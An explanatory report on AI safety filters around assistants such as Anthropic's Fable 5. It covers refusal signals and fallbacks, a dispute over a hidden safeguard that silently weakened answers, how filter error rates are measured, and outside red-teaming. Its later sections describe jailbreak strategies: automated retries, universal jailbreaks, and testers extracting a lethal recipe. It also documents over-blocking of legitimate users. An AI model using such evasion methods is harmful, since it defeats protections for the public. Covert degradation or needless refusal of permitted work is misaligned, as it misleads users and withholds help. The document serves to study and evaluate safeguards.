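After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger the filter again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a less capable model themselves.

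The notice can be puzzling because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user may trigger a switch with a document that somebody else wrote. Opus, the second model, has its own filters, so it may also block the request.

### Signals to developers

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable through the API, the developer's program receives a response with the code 200 and the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: hacking, biological harm, frontier AI development, extraction of reasoning, and general harms. The category can also be empty. Because code 200 means success, a monitoring tool that counts errors won't count refusals. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, with an alert on the gap between the two.

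That gap can grow when the service is busy. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns the refusal without trying the fallback. The developer must also request the fallback in every call. If a "try again" button in the pharmacy's app sent its requests without that setting, customers who pressed it after a block would get another refusal.

Establishing which model wrote an answer takes some care. After a fallback, the API sends later messages in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers lack the usual marker of a switch, because no model has declined a request, but the response still names the model that wrote them. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so two models may have written parts of one answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace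 (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, add that when several agents share a task, only the agent whose request the classifier blocked changes model. A log that records only the model the developer requested will therefore attribute some answers to Fable that Opus, the fallback model, wrote in whole or in part.

Developers can also be charged for a blocked request. In June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that a request blocked before any output was free. Anthropic now charges for such blocks when they involve biology, frontier AI development or extraction of reasoning, so a biologist may pay for a refusal even if the question was harmless. It says these categories have the fewest false alarms and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Hacking-related blocks are still free if they come before any output.

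Other providers use different signals. Microsoft returns error code 400 for a blocked prompt and can list the severity it found in each category. For a blocked answer, it returns code 200 with the finish reason "content_filter". OpenAI's hacking safeguards return the error code "cyber_policy", which may arrive partway through a streamed answer. Google's Gemini API gives a block reason for a blocked prompt and the finish reason "SAFETY" for a blocked answer. When customers use Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS passes on Anthropic's stop reason and category, but Bedrock's own filters return the business's prewritten reply.

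These differences matter when other software sits between the provider and the application. According to Pydantic, its toolkit for building applications on many providers' models, Pydantic AI, by default raises an error for a filtered response only if the response is empty. If some text came through before the filter stopped it, the toolkit passes that text on as ordinary output. Developers have to add an option to get an error in that case too. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps the details of Anthropic's refusals but changes the stop reason to "content_filter".

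A company can start using a filter before all users are notified when it fires. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, it used classifiers to reroute suspicious cybersecurity traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of a switch, and the other versions were to follow within days. Until then, some users could apparently get the weaker model without a notice in the product, though the request logs showed which model had answered.

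### The dispute over invisible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5's safeguard against frontier AI development was meant to work without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer a flagged request, such as one about the infrastructure for training large models or the design of AI chips, but less well.

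The card named three ways Anthropic could weaken an answer: modifying the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction (steering vectors), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically adds a small set of trained weights to the model. Steering and fine-tuning change how the main model computes its answer, so this safeguard was only partly a guardrail, if a guardrail is something outside the model.

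Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of those organisations' own requests affected could have been much higher. Up to 30% would have received weakened answers if the organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, or up to 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

Anthropic had different reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also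 cited national security after the dispute began. For example, it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

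Many critics objected that users could no longer trust the answers. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, argued in his publication Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did openly for biology and hacking. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academics could not benchmark the model or use it for public-interest AI research.

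Others suspected a commercial motive, or thought the restriction would not make anyone safer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected medical research to suffer wherever it involved developing AI.

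Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The system card's changelog records the switch in an entry dated 11 June and lists the passages that changed. Section 7.6 still describes some side effects of the original approach. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model, but the released version did not increase the signs of distress.

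The reversal addressed the main complaint about trust but not Howard's objection, because the restriction remained and Anthropic could use its own model as before.

Anthropic's point about probing has some merit, because people who see a refusal know they have hit a filter and can reword the request until it passes. But Anthropic had announced the hidden safeguard in a public document, so a rival laboratory would have known to compare Fable's answers with those of another model. Hiding when the safeguard fired also made mistakes harder to correct. A researcher who got a poor answer because of a false positive would not have known there was anything to report, and outsiders could not have checked the claim that such cases were rare. These mistakes could also have done more damage than mistaken refusals, because a researcher who is refused help with a training program can look for it elsewhere,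 while one who receives subtly worse code may run it and believe the results.

### Flags without follow-up

A filter can also work correctly and change nothing. If the pharmacy chain set its self-harm filter to annotate messages, a distressed customer's message would go to the model as usual, and the chain's software would receive a severity level. Nothing else would happen unless the chain had programmed a response or assigned somebody to read the severity levels.

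In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The claims about missing intervention and directions to seek help can both be true, because a model can recommend a helpline in its answers while a separate classifier's flags lead to no further action.

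OpenAI's policy at the time treated threats to others differently from self-harm. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarises a 2025 company blog post saying that human moderators could review conversations that suggested a risk of serious harm to others and might refer them to the police. The company would not contact the police about users who expressed suicidal intent, so even a correct, high-confidence flag for self-harm would not have led to a referral. ChatGPT would instead direct those users to professional help.

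## How often do filters err, and how is that measured?

A filter errs when it lets through content it should block, or blocks content it should let through. To count these errors, someone has to collect examples, label each with the correct decision and compare the filter's decisions with the labels. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests the filter that detects questions about a customer's own treatment. Its pharmacists read 1,000 old messages and label 100 as questions for a pharmacist and 900 as ordinary. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 88 of the 100 and 18 of the 900.

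The filter caught 88 of the 100 messages it should block, so its recall is 88%. It also blocked 18 of the 900 messages it should allow, so its false positive rate is 2%. Precision is the share of a filter's blocks that are correct. This filter blocked 106 messages, and 88 of those blocks were correct, so its precision is 83%.

| Threshold | Pharmacist questions blocked | Ordinary questions blocked | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
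|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 63 | 96% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 18 | 88% | 2% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 3 | 70% | 0.3% | 96% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 8 more of the questions the chain wants to catch, but also blocks 45 more that it doesn't. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. That would take a classifier that separates the two groups better, which the chain may not be able to buy. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes hosted moderation services such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's as efficient but weak on content whose meaning depends on context, as the meaning of Anna's question does.

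Aegis-Guard, a filter built on Meta's Llama Guard, offers a choice of strictness without a numeric threshold, as Qwen3Guard does with its strict and loose modes. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Aegis-Guard's Defensive version treats borderline content as unsafe, and its Permissive version treats it as safe.

Anthropic applies its safety margin to hacking as well as biology. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It conceded that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

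### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If an assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate will block 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 0.2%.

If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 95,000 and wrongly block 49,500, so 66% of its blocks would be correct.

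Test sets usually contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does, so a precision measured on them does not carry over. The F1 score that most filter developers report has the same defect, because it combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a test set where half the examples are harmful, the filter in this example has a precision of 99.5% and an F1 score of 97 out of 100. On the daily traffic, its F1 score is 0.4. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the share of harmful examples in this way, so they are the better figures to record, provided the test examples resemble the traffic the filter will handle.

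The rarity of harmful requests also makes recall much harder to measure than the false positive rate. A developer can draw a random sample of traffic, have people read whatever the filter flagged, and count nearly all of it as mistakes. They would have to read about 100,000 messages to find one harmful request this way. Developers therefore write harmful examples, or search for them with another classifier, and the recall they report applies to those examples.

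### Adding a second check

A two-stage filter can avoid most of these false alarms by blocking only the requests that its slower second classifier also flags. Suppose the second classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | First filter alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | 95 | about 90 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 500 |
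| Precision | 0.2% | 15% |

Recall falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, because a harmful request now has two chances to get through, but the assistant makes about 49,500 fewer mistaken blocks a day. For each additional harmful request that gets through, roughly 10,000 harmless ones are no longer blocked. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the harmful requests are for.

These results assume that the two stages err independently, which is unlikely. If one classifier flags a harmless question about snake venom, the other probably will too. If the slower classifier wrongly confirmed 10% of the flagged harmless requests instead of 1%, there would be 5,000 mistaken blocks and precision would drop below 2%. Shared tendencies do help recall slightly, since the harmful requests that the first filter catches tend to be the obvious ones, and the slower classifier may confirm more than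 95% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier share relatively few mistakes, which therefore helps mainly to keep false alarms down.

An input filter and an output filter usually combine the opposite way, since either can block an exchange alone. If the same two classifiers each checked everything, a flag from either was enough to block, and their errors were independent, recall would be 99.75% and there would be nearly 150,000 mistaken blocks a day. Estimating the error rates of the filters around a model therefore requires knowing the rule that combines them as well as which filters are present.

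### Anthropic's figures for biology and hacking

Biology-related fallbacks fell 85% after Anthropic's update of August 2026, but the drop could reflect fewer false positives, more missed dangerous requests, or both. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update and 150 after it. If the new classifier still caught everything dangerous that the old one had caught, at least 850 of the original 1,000 were requests that the new rules allow, so the old classifier's precision under those rules was at most 15%. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. But if the new classifier misses some dangerous requests that the old one stopped, part of the drop is lost recall.

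Telling these apart requires the recall of both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, and Anthropic published neither figure. In September, Anthropic restated the result more narrowly. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones.

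The September announcement also gives two versions of the hacking figure: the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages would match only if mistakes made up about the same share of interventions before and after. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocking a search for a hard-to-find vulnerability, as intended in June, would therefore count as a mistake in September. A policy change like this can reduce interventions and make the product much more useful without making the classifier more accurate.

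The system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more informative about recall. Anthropic tested the classifiers on harmful requests from the categories of hacking it intends to block, and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flag practically all of the requests. Even if a filter catches all of 300 independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

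A filter's measured error rate depends on where the test examples come from. For its tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic used traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and a language model had then graded, so requests the probes missed could not be included. Fable 5.1's defence also begins with a probe, so the test may leave out the requests most likely to get past it. The test can still reveal differences between models, because the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 failed to catch all the searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a kind of search Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

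To measure mistaken blocks, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from users of two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. On vulnerability searches in source code, it did slightly better than Opus 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says the difference is likely within noise. Real sessions are better for this measurement than invented ones, but if the grading model and the classifier misclassify the same defensive sessions, those errors aren't counted.

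The card reports an over-refusal rate of 0% on the API, which is easy to confuse with these results. That rate comes from tests of the model alone, with the production filters off.

### Prompts the filter has not seen

Independent tests of commercial filters are rare, partly because providers' terms restrict adversarial testing. Freely downloadable filters are easier to examine. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every filter with separate results for the two sets had lower accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

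The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Accuracy on the public set therefore depends partly on allowing harmless prompts, while accuracy on the new set is almost entirely recall, the share of harmful prompts a filter catches. Recall for each set can be calculated from Young's totals, but only as a range, because it depends on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each filter allowed.

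| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and very large for the three strongest filters, but it nearly disappears for Llama Guard 3 8B. That filter caught about a fifth of harmful prompts whether or not they were new, and its apparent fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the change in the mix.

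Young suggests that the strong filters may have seen the public prompts, or close variants, during training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. Training on material from the same source as the test is common and often disclosed. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) labels the published scores of two rival filters "in-domain" because their training data covered the same collections as the tests. It reports its own filter's results separately for familiar and unfamiliar collections, which at least lets a buyer see which kind of score they are reading.

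There are other reasons for caution about the low figures on new prompts. Young wrote the prompts, they are all in English, and the margin of error is about 8 points. Some prompts also look harmless. One published example is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many operators would want answered. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, but a filter whose policy allows general questions about security would be scored as wrong for following that policy.

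Young also found that smaller filters beat larger ones from the same family, and suggests that they may generalise better. For Llama Guard 3, a simpler explanation is that the smaller filter blocks far more prompts of both kinds, which raises accuracy on a test where 65% of the prompts are harmful. The 1B version blocked 58% of the harmful prompts and 36% of the harmless ones, while the 8B version blocked 22% and 3%. At those rates, the 1B version would wrongly block about 3.6 million of the 10 million daily requests in the earlier example, compared with 270,000 for the 8B version. Finding out which is the better classifier would require adjusting them to the same false positive rate and then comparing recall.

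Two of the ten filters sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron filter did this in 13.6% of its responses and an IBM filter in 11.1%, and in some cases they wrote the harmful material they were supposed to detect. An operator who uses such a filter has to decide what the software should do with an answer that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

Even a fair sample of new prompts would be a poor guide to how well a filter resists deliberate evasion. A fixed test measures the average over its examples, but someone trying to get past a filter needs only one success and can learn from each refusal. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, so a persistent attacker may do better or worse than that. SC Media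 reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5, the safeguards blocked every hacking task when nobody tried to evade them, but an automated attacker that could go back and retry succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts.

### When developers write the test

A developer that tests its own filter usually writes the policy, the examples and the labels. The test examples tend to cover the same cases as the training examples, often because the same people wrote both. The test then shows whether the filter learned the cases they thought of, but little about the ones they overlooked.

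Correcting the labels in a test set can substantially change a filter's measured error rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a small open filter, gives error rates on English text before and after the filter's developers corrected labels they considered wrong. With the same filter, the share of harmful content missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and the false positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. The corrections may well be right, since public test sets contain many wrong labels. But if developers recheck only the examples where the filter's output differed from the label, every correction improves the score, and examples where both were wrong remain uncorrected.

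Tests also change between publications. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests on claude.ai. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists 99.54% for Fable 5, which cuts the failure rate by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. These results are for the model and its system prompt without the production filters, but a filter's score can shift for the same reason. Recall figures are therefore hard to compare unless they are reported with the date and version of the test.

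### Languages and dialects

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose the pharmacy's filter wrongly blocks 2% of all harmless questions. If 5% of harmless questions come from customers who write in a dialect, and the filter blocks 12% of theirs, it blocks about 1.5% of everyone else's. Customers who write in the dialect are then about eight times as likely to have a harmless question blocked.

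Anthropic tests its models' refusals in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but its headline results combine them. For example, the Fable 5.1 card gives one over-refusal rate for all seven.

In an unfamiliar language, a filter may block harmless text or miss harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how a classifier could learn to give text a higher risk score just for being in a non-Latin script, if most of the Arabic or Hindi examples in its training data were harmful. Its developers built their multilingual training data to prevent this, and they check the filter on PolyGuardPrompts, a public set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages. They point out that tests in English can't establish whether a filter separates harmful from harmless text in the same way in other languages. However, PolyGuardPrompts consists of translated English data, so it may miss slang,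 insults and local topics that have no English original.

The measure used determines which of these failures a test can detect. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares 11 multilingual filters and reports recall, the false positive rate and F1 for ordinary requests. For requests disguised as attacks, it reports only the share that each filter flags as unsafe. A filter that blocked every sentence in Hindi would score 100% on the Hindi part of that second measure. *BabelSafe* also introduces its own filter, so the comparison isn't entirely impartial.

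The best evidence on dialect comes from image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrites each of 4,616 Standard American English prompts in African American Vernacular English and in Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Because the content stays the same, a difference in the filter's result points to the dialect. One text filter, NSFW-T, flagged too many harmless dialect prompts. In the paper's leading example, rewriting a prompt in African American Vernacular English raised its toxicity score by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push a harmless prompt past most thresholds. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed harmful prompts in dialect.

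An operator can't fix both problems by moving a threshold, because the first filter needs a higher threshold for dialect and the second needs a lower one. The researchers also tested whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general, and concluded that the bias was specific to dialect. But their prompts are rewritten captions and test items, and real speakers mix dialect and standard forms more freely, so the size of the effect could differ in ordinary use.

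Similar results exist for text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged African American English, even when the text didn't mention race. It traces part of the problem to training data. Filters that clean the text used to train language models remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, so the models are trained on less of it. Most current safety classifiers are language models, so an earlier filter's false positives can contribute to a later filter's mistakes.

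### Who bears the false positives

Mistaken blocks mostly affect people whose ordinary work or worries resemble something dangerous. In its August announcement, Anthropic promised fewer interruptions for people interpreting lab results or trying to understand symptoms, for students, and for healthcare professionals with clinical tasks, which suggests who had been affected in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the update, users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI had recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

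Professional biologists gained less from the update. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, including those for drug development. Anthropic does not count these as false positives, because its policy is to block dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. The false positive rate therefore excludes cases such as a vaccine researcher who gets a worse answer.

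In cybersecurity, filter errors mainly affect defenders. Anthropic says its hacking classifiers are not meant to block work such as debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents and reverse-engineering malware. It also acknowledges blocking a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, a further category that leans towards defence. Attackers and defenders may ask for nearly the same thing, and defenders are more likely to ask openly.

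Some of these users leave. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. When security staff move to a model with weaker safeguards, the original filter no longer protects or obstructs anything they do, but its measured error rates don't change.

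The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks complaints about Fable's over-blocking overlook the realistic alternative. His rough estimate is that its safeguards fire on about 5% of a typical user's requests. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the model without them, so users would have had Opus for all of their requests. Anthropic similarly argues that better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch as a whole, but it is weaker for a virologist, whose share of blocked requests may be close to 100%, or for an API developer, who gets no answer to a blocked request without having arranged a fallback.

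We can use precision to put the dispute in figures. The single filter in the earlier example makes about 526 mistaken blocks for every harmful request it stops, so it is worth having if stopping one such request prevents more harm than 526 mistaken blocks cause. For help with a biological weapon, that is easily true even at a much worse ratio, particularly if a mistaken block only means that Opus answers instead. For mild profanity in a pharmacy chat, it probably isn't true, because some of the 526 would be customers like Anna with a question about their medicines.

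Anthropic gives vetted professionals a version with looser filters, which reduces false positives for them without changing the threshold for everyone else. Its programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, so virologists elsewhere, such as in Nairobi or Lyon, still got Opus.

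## How much do filters lower the risk of a deployed assistant?

Filters lower the risk mainly by making harmful help take more time and effort to get. How much they lower it depends on who wants the help, how often that person can try and what they could get elsewhere. To assess the reduction, a developer needs a risk profile, which describes who could do what harm with the assistant, how likely that is and how severe the harm would be. Reassessing the same profile with the guardrails in place gives the residual risk.

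Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 includes such a profile for biological weapons. Its main concern is people without expert training who have months to spend on the project. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and casualties have been limited, so the likelihood is low and very uncertain. To indicate severity, the report cites Covid-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Even tiny probabilities matter when the harm is this large. If an unfiltered model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 1 in 100,000, it would add 100 expected deaths a year. A filter that removed 90% of that increase would prevent 90 of them.

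The pharmacy chatbot's main danger, by contrast, is a wrong answer about medicines, which any customer could receive without meaning any harm. Such answers may be fairly common, and each would usually hurt one person at most.

In both cases the expected harm is a product of four terms:

expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt gets help × chance that the help leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened × severity

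For the pharmacy, an "attempt" is just a question. Filters mostly reduce the second term. They may also reduce the number of attempts if people give up, but they don't affect severity.

### Repeated attempts and overlapping layers

A filter's miss rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through, is not enough to calculate the second term, because people can try again. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

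| Miss rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |

Someone who can make 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting past the filter that misses 1% of attempts. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5%. Replacing the filter with one that misses a tenth as many would lower it only to 18%. But closing accounts works only if new ones are hard to get, since 40 accounts with five attempts each allow 200 attempts again.

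Automation makes it easy to make hundreds of attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AI system that refused a request from testers at UK AISI for a lethal mixture. The testers then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

Some harms require an attacker to get past the filter more than once. If a project needs 30 useful answers and the filter misses 1% of attempts, getting them would take about 3,000 attempts, which any provider that watches its accounts should notice. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests. If it works on three quarters of requests, 30 answers take about 40 attempts. Developers and testers therefore pay more attention to universal jailbreaks than to isolated failures.

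Several layers of protection help less than their number suggests. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model and offline monitoring in addition to classifiers. Suppose an assistant has two layers, either of which can block a request, and each misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second layer catches 90 of the 100 that got past the first, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If both miss the same 100 requests, the second layer adds nothing and the combined rate is 10%. In general:

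combined miss rate = miss rate of layer A × miss rate of layer B on what A missed

If filter layers A and B each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. The combined rate can be lower if B is especially good at catching what A misses, which is a reason to combine different kinds of filter. Attackers raise the rate by searching for requests that get past both layers. If B misses 40% of what A missed, the combined rate is 4%, and fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 87%, compared with 39% at a combined rate of 1%. A developer that tests each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates is assuming independence, and could underestimate the combined rate by a factor of ten if B misses everything A misses. Testing the layers together avoids the assumption.

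### The same model with and without its filters

The clearest comparison is between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. In their system card, Anthropic reports a hacking test it developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The model receives 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. It has to turn a crash into a full exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. Each group is tried five times, for a total of 250 trials.

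In a test of browser exploits, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off produced full exploits in 245 cases, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not be enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.1. It says that the classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of hacking ability and that on most interfaces flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. It infers that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and gives attackers no additional help. The filters therefore reduce the model's hacking ability to that of an older model, which still has some. The reduction is probably large, since Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development.

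The inference is sound for users who ask plainly for what they want, because the tests use the same kind of request. It does not cover people who disguise their aim, for whom adversarial test results are better evidence.

It also leaves out searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to perform itself. Allowing these searches probably adds little risk. In a separate test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which the public could already use for such searches, found one in 79.4%. The two models differed much more in exploiting the flaws they found, which is the step the classifiers are meant to block. Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade, control over what the program does next, on 17 targets, and Opus 5 did so on 4.

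OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 allow a more direct comparison, because OpenAI counted forbidden images before and after filtering. An equivalent result for Fable 5.1 would require rerunning the 250 Firefox trials with the classifiers on, then again with someone trying to get past them.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic hired outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards before release. These are their results, as Anthropic reports them:

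| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, on tasks that each required an exploit for a publicly known flaw | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | An automated attacker on 24 files with known flaws | Flaws identified, which the policy allows, but no working exploit |
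| Gray Swan, chat | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for none of the harmful questions and 2 of the dual-use ones |

These are good results, and the tests were large enough to rule out an easily found weakness. They are less informative about rare weaknesses, because with no successes on 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could still be about 3%. The testers were also working for Anthropic, which reviewed Trajectory Labs' transcripts and decided which of the 11 reported breaks counted.

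Anthropic's own automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task and can go back and retry after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

UK AISI measures robustness by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its results cover several developers:

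| System tested | Type of request | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | Not specified | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The first two results come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For the earlier system the testers used a publicly known method, and for the later one they had to develop their own. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The filters delayed the testers, but the answers they eventually extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

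The range of 30 minutes to five hours comes from the head of its red team, the group that simulates attacks, in the undated talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder reports the GPT-5.5 result. The technique worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those updates, and nobody outside OpenAI has established how much they helped.

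Robustness also varies within a single model. UK AISI's testers found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

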